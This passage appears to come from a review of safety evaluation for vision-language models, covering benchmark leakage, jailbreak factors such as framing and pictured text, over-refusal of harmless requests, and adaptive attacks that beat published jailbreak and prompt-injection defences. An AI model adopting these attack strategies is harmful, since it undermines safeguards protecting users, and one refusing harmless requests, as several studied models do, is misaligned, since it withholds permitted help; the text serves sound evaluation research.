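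The corrected split keeps 88 pairs in which the two images match in size and a classifier trained on file metadata fails to pick out the dangerous one. The size rule does no better than chance on these pairs. A new metadata classifier trained within the split still found a weak signal, though the confidence interval includes chance. Because the split is small, differences of up to 4.5 points between the commercial models could be due to chance, including most of those among the models in second to fifth place.

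### What the request alone reveals

Barrios and Barrios also tested 14 open models with the image removed, to see how well they could identify unsafe cases from the text alone. They measured this by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every unsafe case scores above every safe one.

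| Benchmark | Accuracy of the image-size rule | Best AUROC from the request alone |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 82.3% | 0.500 |
| MSSBench embodied | at most 51.3% | 0.718 |
| VSCBench | at most 51.3% | 0.500 |
| ASIMOV | at most 52.8% | 0.758 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO, merged | at most 58.2% | 0.760 |
| HoliSafe | at most 56.1% | 0.914 |

HoliSafe has the strongest text cue. Its pairs share one image and differ in the request. The open model Molmo2-O-7B scored 0.914 from the request alone and 0.874 with the image, and seven of the 14 models did better without the image. HoliSafe can test whether a model recognises a harmful request, but its scores are weak evidence about how the model uses images.

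The embodied part of MSSBench uses simulator scenes. In 150 of its pairs, the two requests are identical, and no model's AUROC on these pairs exceeded 0.60. When the requests differed, ten of the 14 models ranked the cases better without the image. So the models' success on this part came mainly from the text.

Lou and colleagues list all of MSSBench as having visual leakage. The audit supports this for the embodied part but not for the chat part, where both scenes come with the same request. Leakage can vary within one benchmark, which is a reason to measure it separately for each part.

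### Ranking a scene as riskier and labelling it unsafe

A model may rate one scene as more dangerous than another but still label both safe. In one MSSBench pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, and the image shows either a rail yard from above or a view from the track. Barrios and Barrios had two small open models label each scene and compared the probabilities of the answers "unsafe" and "safe". The probability of "unsafe" rose from 8.5% for the rail yard to 26.9% for the track with Qwen3.5-2B, and from 1.8% to 70.4% with LFM2.5-VL-3B. Both models rated the track as riskier, but only LFM2.5-VL-3B passed the 50% threshold for labelling it unsafe.

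When asked the photographers' question without being told to judge safety, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track. A model that labels a situation correctly when told to judge safety may therefore not warn a user who asks an ordinary question.

Across the 600 pairs, Qwen3.5-2B ranked the dangerous scene higher in 88.0% but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Part of this gap would appear in any model, since random scores would rank half of the pairs correctly and label at most about a quarter of them correctly. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the ranking rate R with the accuracy A on single scenes, which was 69.8%. They divide the difference into three parts:

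R − A = (A\* − A) + (AUROC − A\*) + (R − AUROC).

A\* is the accuracy with the best possible threshold for calling a scene unsafe. For Qwen3.5-2B, the formula gives 18.2 = 9.2 + 6.9 + 2.1 points. A better threshold would recover 9.2 points. No threshold would recover the next 6.9 points, because some safe scenes score higher than some dangerous ones. The last 2.1 points come from scores that are comparable within a pair but not between different situations.

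A defence that makes a model more cautious lowers its threshold for flagging danger, so the model misses fewer dangers even if it has not become any better at recognising them. Barrios and Barrios averaged the scores of two models and set the threshold to miss about 10% of the dangerous scenes. That threshold let through only 65.3% of the safe scenes on MSSBench chat and 20.1% on the embodied part. A benchmark with only dangerous items would give the lower threshold a better score without measuring how many safe scenes it blocks.

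They also collected ordinary answers to 150 of the chat pairs and used three other models to judge whether each answer warned of any risk. Qwen3.5-2B gave a warning in 55.3% of the dangerous scenes and 45.3% of the safe ones, while LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter of each. Yet when asked for a label, both models ranked more than 90% of these pairs correctly. The models had some information about the danger but rarely used it in their advice. All 14 open models in the audit have fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

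### Varying one factor at a time

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, designed a benchmark in which they can change one factor of a jailbreak and keep the others fixed. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five image contexts and two carriers. The carrier is the form of the instruction, which is either typed text or a picture of the text. This makes

272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 items.

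They ran all the items on 16 models, with GPT-5 as the judge. Attack success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, so the benchmark is far from saturated for comparing models. GPT-5 judged its own responses, so its score would be more convincing with a different judge, even though its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts overall.

| Factor | Comparison | ASR (%) |
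|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | least and most successful of 18 categories | 26.69 and 58.79 |
| Framing | least and most successful of six | 23.0 and 64.4 |
| Image context | no image; range over the five contexts | 34.77; 43.22 to 47.73 |
| Carrier | picture of text; typed text | 40.59 and 50.70 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing matters most. Averaged over the models, the ASR was about 41 percentage points higher with the most successful framing than the least successful. GPT-5 had an ASR of 0.00% with one framing and 8.82% with another, so a benchmark with only one framing could make it look perfectly safe. But for 14 of the 16 models, the choice of request made a bigger difference than the framing. That comparison is uneven, because the extremes among 272 requests will usually be further apart than the extremes among six framings.

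The image controls are the most useful part for studying leakage. Compared with no image, a blank image raised the ASR by 2.19 points, images of random noise or nature raised it by less than one point, and images related to the task raised it by 8.45 to 12.96 points. The content of the image therefore mattered more than its presence. Pictures of danger also made harmful answers more common, although one might expect them to alert the model.

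For seven of the 16 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, the ASR was higher with a picture of danger than with an authorisation document, although Wang and colleagues stress that authorisation documents had the largest effect of the image contexts. Images explain only part of the models' vulnerability, since they complied with about a third of the items without any image.

### When a misread image counts as safe

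Pictures of text had a lower ASR than typed text, but a model that can't read a picture can't follow the instruction in it either. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a conditional attack success rate, which leaves out the inputs that the model misread:

conditional ASR = successes / (responses − misread inputs).

Suppose two models comply with 60% of the harmful requests they understand and never give a harmful answer to one they misread. If one model misreads 5% of the images and the other misreads 80%, their attack success rates (ASRs) will be 57% and 12%. Both have a conditional ASR of 60%, measured only on the requests they understand, but the second model looks much safer. If it got better at reading images, its ASR would rise even if it were no more willing to comply.

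In MMJailBench, models misread 4.14% of the pictured instructions and 0.37% of the typed ones. Excluding the misread instructions raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 40.59% to 42.34% for pictures and from 50.70% to 50.89% for typed text. This narrows the gap from 10.11 to 8.55 points, so misreading explains only a small part of it on average.

Misreading could still matter for a single model, because the 4.14% is an average over all 16. Each model received 8,160 pictured instructions, so the average would be the same if one model had misread two thirds of them and the others none. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the published figures imply an ASR of about 67% with typed text and 16% with pictures. Its conditional ASR for pictures would be 16% if it had misread none of them, and about 48% if every misreading had come from this model. The published figures therefore don't show whether the model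 is fairly safe with pictured instructions or just reads them badly.

The conditional ASR also misses some reading failures. The judge, GPT-5, counts an input as misread if, for example, the model only transcribes it or gives a meaningless response. But a bare refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request. Earlier results include likely misreadings of this kind, such as MiniGPT-4's apology that it could not generate images. An evaluator could measure reading separately by giving the model harmless instructions in the same kind of picture and counting how many it follows.

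### Testing internal signals as well as behaviour

The tests so far rely on what models write. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, propose that evaluators also look for safety signals inside a model. They want benchmarks to report four properties separately:

- whether a simple classifier can detect danger from the model's internal vectors;
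- whether this signal depends on the combination of text and image;
- whether editing the signal changes the model's behaviour or a measurement close to it;
- whether the same edit leaves the handling of harmless inputs intact.

One controlled test used LlavaGuard, a VLM made for safety classification, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general model. The task was to recognise implicit toxicity, where the harm depends on the text and image together. A classifier trained on Qwen3.5's internal vectors was right about 88% of the time. However, it gave implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.812 with both text and image, and 0.824 without the image. It therefore seems to have relied almost entirely on the text, even though the task should require the image.

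To isolate the effect of combining text and image, Park and colleagues took the vector for the full pair, subtracted the vectors for the text alone and the image alone, and added the average vector for harmless pairs. With this residual, the LlavaGuard classifier assigned implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.862 for the full pair but 0.017 for the text alone, so the signal in LlavaGuard does depend on the combination. In Qwen3.5, the residual gave almost the same result with and without the image.

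The edits also had different effects in LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5. In LlavaGuard, switching off four to eight selected internal features removed the signal for implicit toxicity, and a second classifier still recognised harmless inputs. Switching off only one feature made it label every harmless input as openly toxic. For Qwen3.5, Park and colleagues found no setting that removed the signal while harmless inputs were still recognised.

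LlavaGuard's written responses improved much less than its internal signal. On 200 HoliSafe items where a safe text and a safe image combine into something dangerous, the strongest edit lowered the share of unsafe responses from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. It caused no failures on 200 harmless items. Most responses to the dangerous items were still unsafe after the edit, so control over an internal signal can't replace tests of behaviour.

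Park and colleagues agree that their profile doesn't certify safety. Their results cover only one layer of each model and one way of finding features, and the two models have different purposes, so the comparison can't show why they differ. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial products. It is more practical for these evaluators to compare the model's responses with and without the image. If both tests are possible, the internal one can show whether a signal comes from the text even when the responses don't.

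### Controls for a score that should depend on the image

These studies point to a few inexpensive controls, which an evaluator can add to most existing benchmarks:

- A text-only run gives the model the same text without the image. If the safety rate hardly changes, the score provides little evidence that the model recognised danger in the images.
- A blank-image run replaces the picture with a plain one of the same size. It separates the effect of the picture's content from the effect of having an image at all, and avoids some of the odd refusals that occur when a question refers to a missing picture.
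- A matched-pair run combines the same text with a safe image and a dangerous one from similar sources. The model gets credit only if it handles both properly.

Matched pairs are the strongest of these controls because a model that refuses everything gets none of the pairs right. Random guessing gets about a quarter. The pairs can still contain cues like those in MSSBench chat, so benchmark builders should also check how well a program can predict the labels from image size and other file properties.

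For pictures of text, the evaluator should add a reading test and report the conditional ASR for each model. Each run needs the same judge and settings as the original. None of these controls corrects a judge's errors.

One reply to the criticism of leakage is that requests with openly harmful text still matter in practice. People who want help with fraud have no reason to hide their intention in a photograph if a typed request works, and the models in MMJailBench complied with 34.77% of the items without any image. A developer who found such failures would have to fix them, whether or not they depended on the image.

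The reply is right about the value of these items but wrong about what a good score on them means. If a model refuses every item in VLSafe, that is evidence that it refuses harmful requests of that kind when an image is present, but not that it would notice a missing bicycle helmet or a train track. An evaluator can include both kinds of items in one benchmark and score them separately. If a developer has to choose one kind, the choice depends on the product. A public chatbot will receive many openly harmful requests, while an assistant that advises people about what their camera shows will more often face harmless questions about dangerous scenes.

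## Tests on harmless inputs and the cost of refusal

A program that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on any list of harmful items. A better judge wouldn't change this score because the refusals are harmless, unlike answers that comply but add an apology.

Suppose instead that a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table compares three invented systems.

| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Balanced accuracy |
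|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Mostly tells the two apart | 5 | 8 | 93.5% |
| Has no defence | 80 | 1 | 59.5% |

By ASR alone, the program that refuses everything is the safest of the three. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of error:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − ASR) + (1 − over-refusal rate)].

Balanced accuracy is 50% for a program that refuses everything, answers everything, or flips a coin. Ordinary accuracy depends on the mix of items. On VLGuard, where a model should refuse 1,000 of the 1,558 items, a program that refused everything would be right 64% of the time.

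### A model that scored well and could no longer answer

A model can score highly on safety benchmarks while failing tests of general ability. Hu and colleagues compared training methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including text unlearning, which uses only text to train a model out of giving harmful responses. The resulting model had safety rates of 99.80% on FigStep's questions, 99.46% on VLSafe, and, on JailBreakV-28K, 100% for plain requests and 90.35% for jailbreaks. But it scored zero on MME and MM-Vet, two tests of general ability, while the original model scored 29.82 on MM-Vet.

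Hu and colleagues note that the unlearned model produced repetitive output on the ability tests. A judge that looks for harmful content will correctly pass a response that just repeats the same words, so this failure doesn't lower the safety rate. Unlearning doesn't always cause this failure. A related text-only method kept the MM-Vet score at 26.74, with safety rates between 91.79% and 99.01%.

Any test of ordinary ability would expose a model that has broken down completely, but it is harder to notice when a model answers ordinary questions well and refuses harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

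### Harmless pictures and blank images

Guo and colleagues tested for this problem by asking models with safety fine-tuning or a protective prompt to describe safe images and to answer a cleaned set of harmless questions, each given with a blank image. The models often refused.

The caption test is more convincing, because anyone who can see a safe picture can describe it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in the other test can't be answered without their original image. If a user asks what colour the car is and the image is blank, the model should say it can't tell. A count of refusals may include that reply as excessive caution.

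Evaluators could avoid this by recording why a model refused. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) sets up a similar experiment, instructing three VLMs to refuse if the image doesn't contain enough evidence, if the request is dangerous, or simply if they should not answer. An over-refusal test should count only refusals made for safety reasons.

### Refusals that depend on wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) report exact refusal rates for LLaVA models fine-tuned on VLGuard's training data. They tested the models on VLGuard and on SPA-VL, a separate collection of safety-related questions about images. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

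| Training | VLGuard: ASR / harmless refused (%) | VLGuard: balanced accuracy (%) | SPA-VL: ASR / harmless refused (%) | SPA-VL: balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 / 0.36 | 67.7 | 46.42 / 14.72 | 69.4 |
| Safety data mixed into training | 0.23 / 4.48 | 97.6 | 14.34 / 68.68 | 58.5 |
| Safety data added afterwards | 0.23 / 2.69 | 98.5 | 13.58 / 60.38 | 63.0 |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.49 / 2.51 | 97.5 | 18.49 / 16.60 | 82.5 |
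| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.29 / 1.25 | 98.7 | 17.73 / 18.11 | 82.1 |

The model trained with mixed-in safety data refused 4.48% of the harmless items in VLGuard (25 out of 558), but more than two thirds of those in SPA-VL. Safety fine-tuning greatly improved the model's balanced accuracy on VLGuard but reduced it on SPA-VL.

VLGuard's harmless test items come from the same sources as its training data, which probably explains most of the contrast. Some of SPA-VL's harmless questions may also be sensitive, since the original model refused 14.72% of them, but that can't explain a rise to 68.68%. A developer who wants to measure over-refusal therefore needs harmless items from outside the training dataset.

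Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to superficial wording in VLGuard's training questions. One common word appeared in more than 80% of the harmless questions and another appeared only in harmful ones, though neither word has anything to do with danger. When they reworded test questions so that these words suggested the wrong response, the fine-tuned model refused harmless questions and answered harmful ones far more often. With mixed-in safety data, its refusals of harmless VLGuard items rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. Its ASR on harmful items rose from 0.23% to 24.66% with one rewording, and to 54.98% when a harmful response to any of three rewordings counted as a success.

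The original model's ASR also rose, from 64.25% to 90.27% with three rewordings, so not all of the increase is due to fine-tuning. Two controls still support the explanation. Rewording the harmful questions without the misleading cue had little effect on the fine-tuned model, and when Chen and colleagues masked the cue words one at a time, the model's probability of refusing moved in the direction they expected. A shortcut partly explains the near-zero ASR on VLGuard and also caused the needless refusals.

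Their remedy is machine unlearning. Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model to produce a refusal after each harmful question, so the model can learn to rely on any word that predicts the refusal. Unlearning doesn't train the model to produce refusals, which removes the reason to rely on such words. They tried two methods, RMU and NPO. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful inputs towards random ones, while NPO trains the model to move away from its original behaviour on those inputs. Both also train on harmless examples to preserve general ability.

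After rewording, the RMU model had an ASR of 10.18% on VLGuard, again with three attempts, and refused 7.56% of the harmless items. Its accuracy on four tests of ordinary questions about images fell by less than two percentage points. This is a large improvement over fine-tuning, but the refusal rate may understate how often the unlearned model fails to answer harmless questions. On VLGuard's unsafe images, only 4.75% of its responses were refusals, while 93.96% were irrelevant to the question. If it also gave irrelevant responses to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, a count of refusals would miss them. The tests of ordinary questions rule out a general breakdown like the one after text unlearning, but not this narrower failure. To detect it, a judge would have to check whether the model's responses to SPA-VL's harmless questions answer them.

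### Benchmarks made to measure over-refusal

MOSSBench (Li et al., 2024) contains 300 hand-collected harmless requests whose text or image looks sensitive. A lower refusal rate is better, so a model that answers everything gets a perfect score, which is the opposite weakness to that of a jailbreak list. Adding harmful items from another source doesn't fully solve this, because the wording of the requests may then reveal the correct label, as the audit of the merged MOSSBench and SIUO data found. A list of 300 items also can't establish a very low refusal rate. Even with no refusals and fully independent items, the 95% upper bound is 1%, or 10,000 needless refusals per million harmless requests.

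*VSCBench* (2025) measures both how often models refuse safe requests and how often they answer unsafe ones. Its image-based part has 1,800 image-text pairs in which safe and unsafe images look alike, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything will make errors. Both kinds of error were common among the models tested, which included commercial, open and safety-trained ones.

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) covers a less clear-cut case, in which the user's request is harmless but the image contains something harmful. The researchers turned 1,200 harmful instructions into pictures of text and made a harmless counterpart to each instruction by replacing its harmful parts. The model is always asked to describe the image. The best response, which they call a safe completion, describes the picture and warns about the harmful text without giving operational details. The table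 shows six of the 18 models tested and a human baseline.

| Model | Refused, harmless text (%) | Refused, harmful text (%) | Safe completion, harmful text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| Human baseline | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |

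GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate of safe completion among the 18 models, at 12.9%. Ren and colleagues conclude that models mostly either refuse outright or answer without any precaution. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

The refusal and safe completion labels in this table overlap. In the human baseline, every response to harmful text counts as both. For each model, the safe completion rate is also no higher than the refusal rate. Most of GPT-5-Nano's "refusals" may therefore be the kind of response that Ren and colleagues want. They acknowledge the overlap as a limitation. Ranking the systems by refusal rate on harmful text, with lower as better, would put the human baseline last.

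Some responses also count as refusals even though they don't result from caution. In one case, GPT-4.1 followed a harmless instruction written in the image instead of describing the image, and the judge counted this as a refusal. Ren and colleagues attribute most of Llama 4 Scout's failures on harmless text to the same mistake.

Refusals also changed with details of the picture that don't affect its meaning. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the original images with harmful text and 82% of those with a noisy background. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, translating the text into Chinese lowered the share of direct answers from 80% to 61%. Testing only one version of each item can therefore give a misleading refusal rate as well as a misleading ASR.

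Written text in an image seems to cause more refusals than a harmful picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports how often ten models refused harmless questions paired with different kinds of image. For nine of them, the rate was below 26% when the image was harmful and below 7% when there was no image. With pictures of text, it ranged from 10% to 60%. The proposed explanation is that a model that reads the words in a picture handles them much like a typed request. A defence that scores 0% on FigStep should therefore also be tested on harmless pictures of text, such as road signs and lecture slides.

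### A detector that sees only the text

Guo and colleagues tested whether lowering the ASR always increases over-refusal by placing their text-only language model in front of a VLM. If the language model classifies the user's instruction as harmful, the system refuses. Otherwise, the VLM answers.

On some benchmarks, the detector could catch nearly all harmful requests from the text alone. Llama 3.1 8B, with no special instructions, let through only 0.7% of VLSafe's requests. On FigStep, the 70B version let through 35.2% by default but only 2.8% when its instructions named the kind of harm to look for. The detector probably received FigStep's original questions, not the neutral text used in the attack. It did much worse on MM-SafetyBench, where the danger is often in the image. The 8B version let through 77.7% of the items with pictures of text. Adding a description of the image, generated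 by Qwen2-VL-7B, reduced this to 38.3%.

Guo and colleagues then compared the full system, which includes the detector, with the original LLaVA-1.5 models and with versions fine-tuned on VLGuard. The tests paired VLGuard's safe images with both harmless and harmful instructions. For the harmless instructions, they used GPT-4o to estimate how often each system gave the better response. The original models were the most helpful and the least safe. Fine-tuning after the original training made them safer but much less helpful, even though the fine-tuning data came from the same dataset as the test. The full system achieved a better balance between helpfulness and safety.

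The comparison shows that a low ASR does not always require the loss of helpfulness that came with fine-tuning. But it covers only cases where the image is safe and the danger is entirely in the text, so a text-only detector is at no disadvantage. Such a detector would miss the dangers in SaLAD, where the risk appears in the photograph and the text gives no hint of it. Even with a prompt naming the kind of harm, Llama 3.1 8B let through 40.0% of the harmful instructions. Guo and colleagues argue that some of those cases pose little real risk, which may be right, but they give only two examples.

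Over-refusal may not explain the fine-tuned models' loss of helpfulness. In Chen and colleagues' test, the 7B model with safety data added afterwards refused only 2.69% of the same harmless instructions. If Guo and colleagues used the same version, most of the drop in helpfulness must come from answers that GPT-4o rated worse, perhaps because they were shorter or more guarded. A refusal rate alone would not measure that part of the drop.

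Guo and colleagues built the detector to show how little a defence may need to do well on these benchmarks. They don't present it as a better defence.

### Reporting both errors

Evaluations should report at least two rates for every defence, the ASR on harmful items and the refusal rate on harmless ones. The harmless items should resemble the harmful ones in format and subject. Otherwise, a defence that refuses all pictures of text would seem to refuse few harmless inputs when tested only on holiday photographs.

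Balanced accuracy is a useful summary, but it does not show which kind of error a system makes, and most users would care about the difference. A system with an ASR of 20% and no needless refusals scores 90%, and so does one with an ASR of zero and an over-refusal rate of 20%.

Many defences also have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient, such as the score above which a detector blocks a request. An evaluator can measure both error rates at many settings and plot them as a curve. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, treat refusal as a classification of harmful and harmless requests and call a general increase in refusals a "safety shift". Such a shift moves a system along its existing curve, whereas becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones improves the curve itself. An evaluator who has only a single pair of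 error rates can confuse these two changes.

If one defence makes fewer errors of both kinds at every setting, it is the better choice regardless of how bad each error is. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how bad each error is in the intended use. The area under the curve (AUROC) can mislead here because it includes settings that no product would adopt. A developer who can accept needless refusals on at most 1% of harmless requests should compare the defences' ASRs at that refusal rate.

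Safety fine-tuning has no such setting, so researchers can instead train several versions with different amounts of safety data or different shares of harmless examples. This takes more compute, but they can't tell from a single version whether a different mix would have avoided most of the refusals.

### Who should weigh the errors

The choice between two points on a curve depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each error does. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, c_h the cost of answering a harmful request, and c_r the cost of refusing a harmless one, the expected cost per request is

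π × ASR × c_h + (1 − π) × over-refusal rate × c_r.

The second system in the invented example at the start of this section has an ASR of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 8%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests it would answer 50 harmful ones and refuse 79,920 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its refusals would be correct. Refusing everything would prevent the 50 harmful answers but add 919,080 needless refusals, so it would be the better policy only if one harmful answer did as much damage as about 18,400 needless refusals. That may be true of help with a weapon capable of mass killing, but hardly of health advice without a disclaimer, which MM-SafetyBench also counts as a successful attack.

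The weights should therefore differ between kinds of harm, so they cannot be applied to an average over all categories. Ren and colleagues suggest that a medical model should answer sensitive professional questions, while models should be more cautious about serious crime. They leave the trade-off to developers, who know what their product is for.

Developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how to weigh harmful answers against needless refusals, although there is a good case for leaving the decision to people who know the product. A developer may give too little weight to harmful answers, because needless refusals drive away its customers, while the victims of fraud are often people who have never used the product. Someone whose only job is to prevent misuse has the opposite incentive. A single safety score depends on somebody's choice of weights, which usually isn't disclosed. If developers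 publish both error rates for each category, a hospital or a regulator can apply its own weights.

### How to count partial and redirected answers

Many good responses are neither a full answer nor a refusal. Ren and colleagues describe a user who wants to know what a picture says because they are trying to help someone who has written about self-harm. A flat refusal could do real damage here. From the developer's side, they point out that repeating violent or abusive text can cause distress and may break the product's rules. They chose safe completion as a compromise. Someone who thinks a model should simply read out the text will find GPT-5's 2.8% refusal rate reassuring and its 2.2% safe-completion rate unimportant.

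The scoring rule can also favour models trained by unlearning, which mostly change the subject when asked a harmful question, over models that redirect the user sensibly. Chen and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if it was related to the harmful question and was not a refusal. A model that answered a request for bullying tips with advice on settling the quarrel would probably have failed, while one that changed the subject would have passed.

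It is better to have the judge assess separately whether each response contains harmful help and whether it does the harmless part of the request. An irrelevant response then fails the second test without counting as dangerous, and a safe completion passes both. If a request has no harmless part, only the first test applies.

Evaluators may still disagree about a response that does only some of the harmless part of a request. They can calculate the results twice, counting such responses first as successes and then as failures. If the same defence does better both times, the disagreement doesn't affect the ranking.

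## Attacks designed against a known defence

In most of the tests so far, the harmful items come from attacks that predate the defence. An attacker can also study how the defence works, try something, read the refusal and try something else.

A fixed list of attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. Let A be the set of all attacks that a threat model allows, and S the attacks on the list. For the same requests,

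share on which some attack in S succeeds ≤ share on which some attack in A succeeds,

because every attack in S also belongs to A. If the first share is zero, the second could be anything from zero to 100%. Adding more items made with the same attacks narrows the confidence interval around the first share but brings it no closer to the second. The inequality also assumes that the successes are real, since a judge's false alarms can push a score above the true rate. And the listed attacks have to be ones that the attacker could carry out. An attack that requires the model's internal weights says little about a product that hides them.

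### Retests of defences for image classifiers

Researchers in image classification ran into this problem years earlier, when they were trying to stop adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them hid the information that standard attack algorithms use to search for errors, without removing the errors. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the other partly.

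One of the remaining two defences, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its designers' claims, so an adaptive evaluation can support a claim as well as refute it.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen more published defences. The designers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but those were evidently too weak. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrate different strategies, so their thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the whole field. The 2018 result of seven out of nine comes closer to a field-wide rate because it covers nearly all the relevant papers at one conference.

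### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks designed against them. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve. The defences included protective prompts, training on known attacks, detectors, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker should not know.

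Only two of the twelve tests were about jailbreaks. The attacks had an ASR of 98% against RPO, a protective prompt tuned by optimisation, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training. The other ten tests were about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or a document so that an AI system acts against its user.

The table gives results for seven of the prompt injection defences on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The fixed attack is a single standard template. In the adaptive attack, another language model wrote up to 800 attempts per task, basing new ones on the system's earlier responses.

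| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed / adaptive ASR (%) | GPT-5 Mini: fixed / adaptive ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 |
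| MELON (hidden check) | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the seven defences helped. The adaptive attack did show differences, and Spotlighting lowered the ASR from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the results for the other three models they tested. The drop on GPT-5 Mini is too large to be explained by the choice of 80 tasks, but it could reflect variation in the search, which differed a lot between runs and was run only once per task.

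The first row shows that much of the gap between the two attacks does not come from knowing the defence. With no defence in place, the ASR on GPT-5 Mini still rose from zero to 75%. A single template is a much weaker test than hundreds of attempts with feedback on each.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and report that participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios shared with the automated search, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares many people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is a good reason to include human testers in an evaluation, but weaker evidence that a typical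 tester does better than a program.

None of these tests used images. But a VLM user can normally send text with a harmless picture or none at all, so a defence that fails against text attacks will usually fail in a VLM that accepts the same text. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adaptive testing of VLMs, provides some direct evidence for this. Restricting its automated attack to text-only strategies lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 88.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 93.1% to 85.4% against GPT-4o. Text therefore accounted for most of the vulnerability found.

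The exact rates for the twelve defences don't apply to VLMs, because VLMs have a different training history. The tests also don't measure defences that examine the image, such as CIDER, which checks for manipulated pixels.

### Adaptive tests of vision-language models

ARMS is an automated agent that receives a harmful request, tries an attack on a VLM, reads the response and the judge's score, and revises the attack for up to 30 turns. The table compares it with three other methods on 60 requests from StrongREJECT, a text benchmark. X-Teaming is an earlier automated attack that uses only text.

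| Model | Plain request (%) | FigStep (%) | X-Teaming (%) | ARMS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3 | 3.3 | 72.1 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 57.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 1.7 | 86.5 | 93.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 3.1 | 10.8 | 82.7 | 98.5 |

These figures are average judge scores, not shares of requests. In one breakdown for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78.3% of responses got the highest score. GPT-4o ran the attack, judged the responses and was also one of the models attacked, so its row deserves the most caution.

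The four commercial models look equally safe when tested only with FigStep, but X-Teaming separates them widely. Its attack success rate is more than three times as high on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARMS succeeds 79.8% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 95.2% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each method gives a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and an evaluator who stopped at X-Teaming could not have told from its results how low the bound for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

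The same pattern appears after safety training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3-38B on harmful inputs generated by ARMS, paired with refusals and mixed with harmless data. The ASR of SI-Attack, an earlier attack, fell from 67.7% to 0.0%, but ARMS still reached 69.6% on the same requests, down from 98.5%. The score of zero therefore overstates how much safer the training made the model. The training worked better on requests that violate the EU AI Act, where it reduced the ASR of ARMS from 87.7% to 29.2%.

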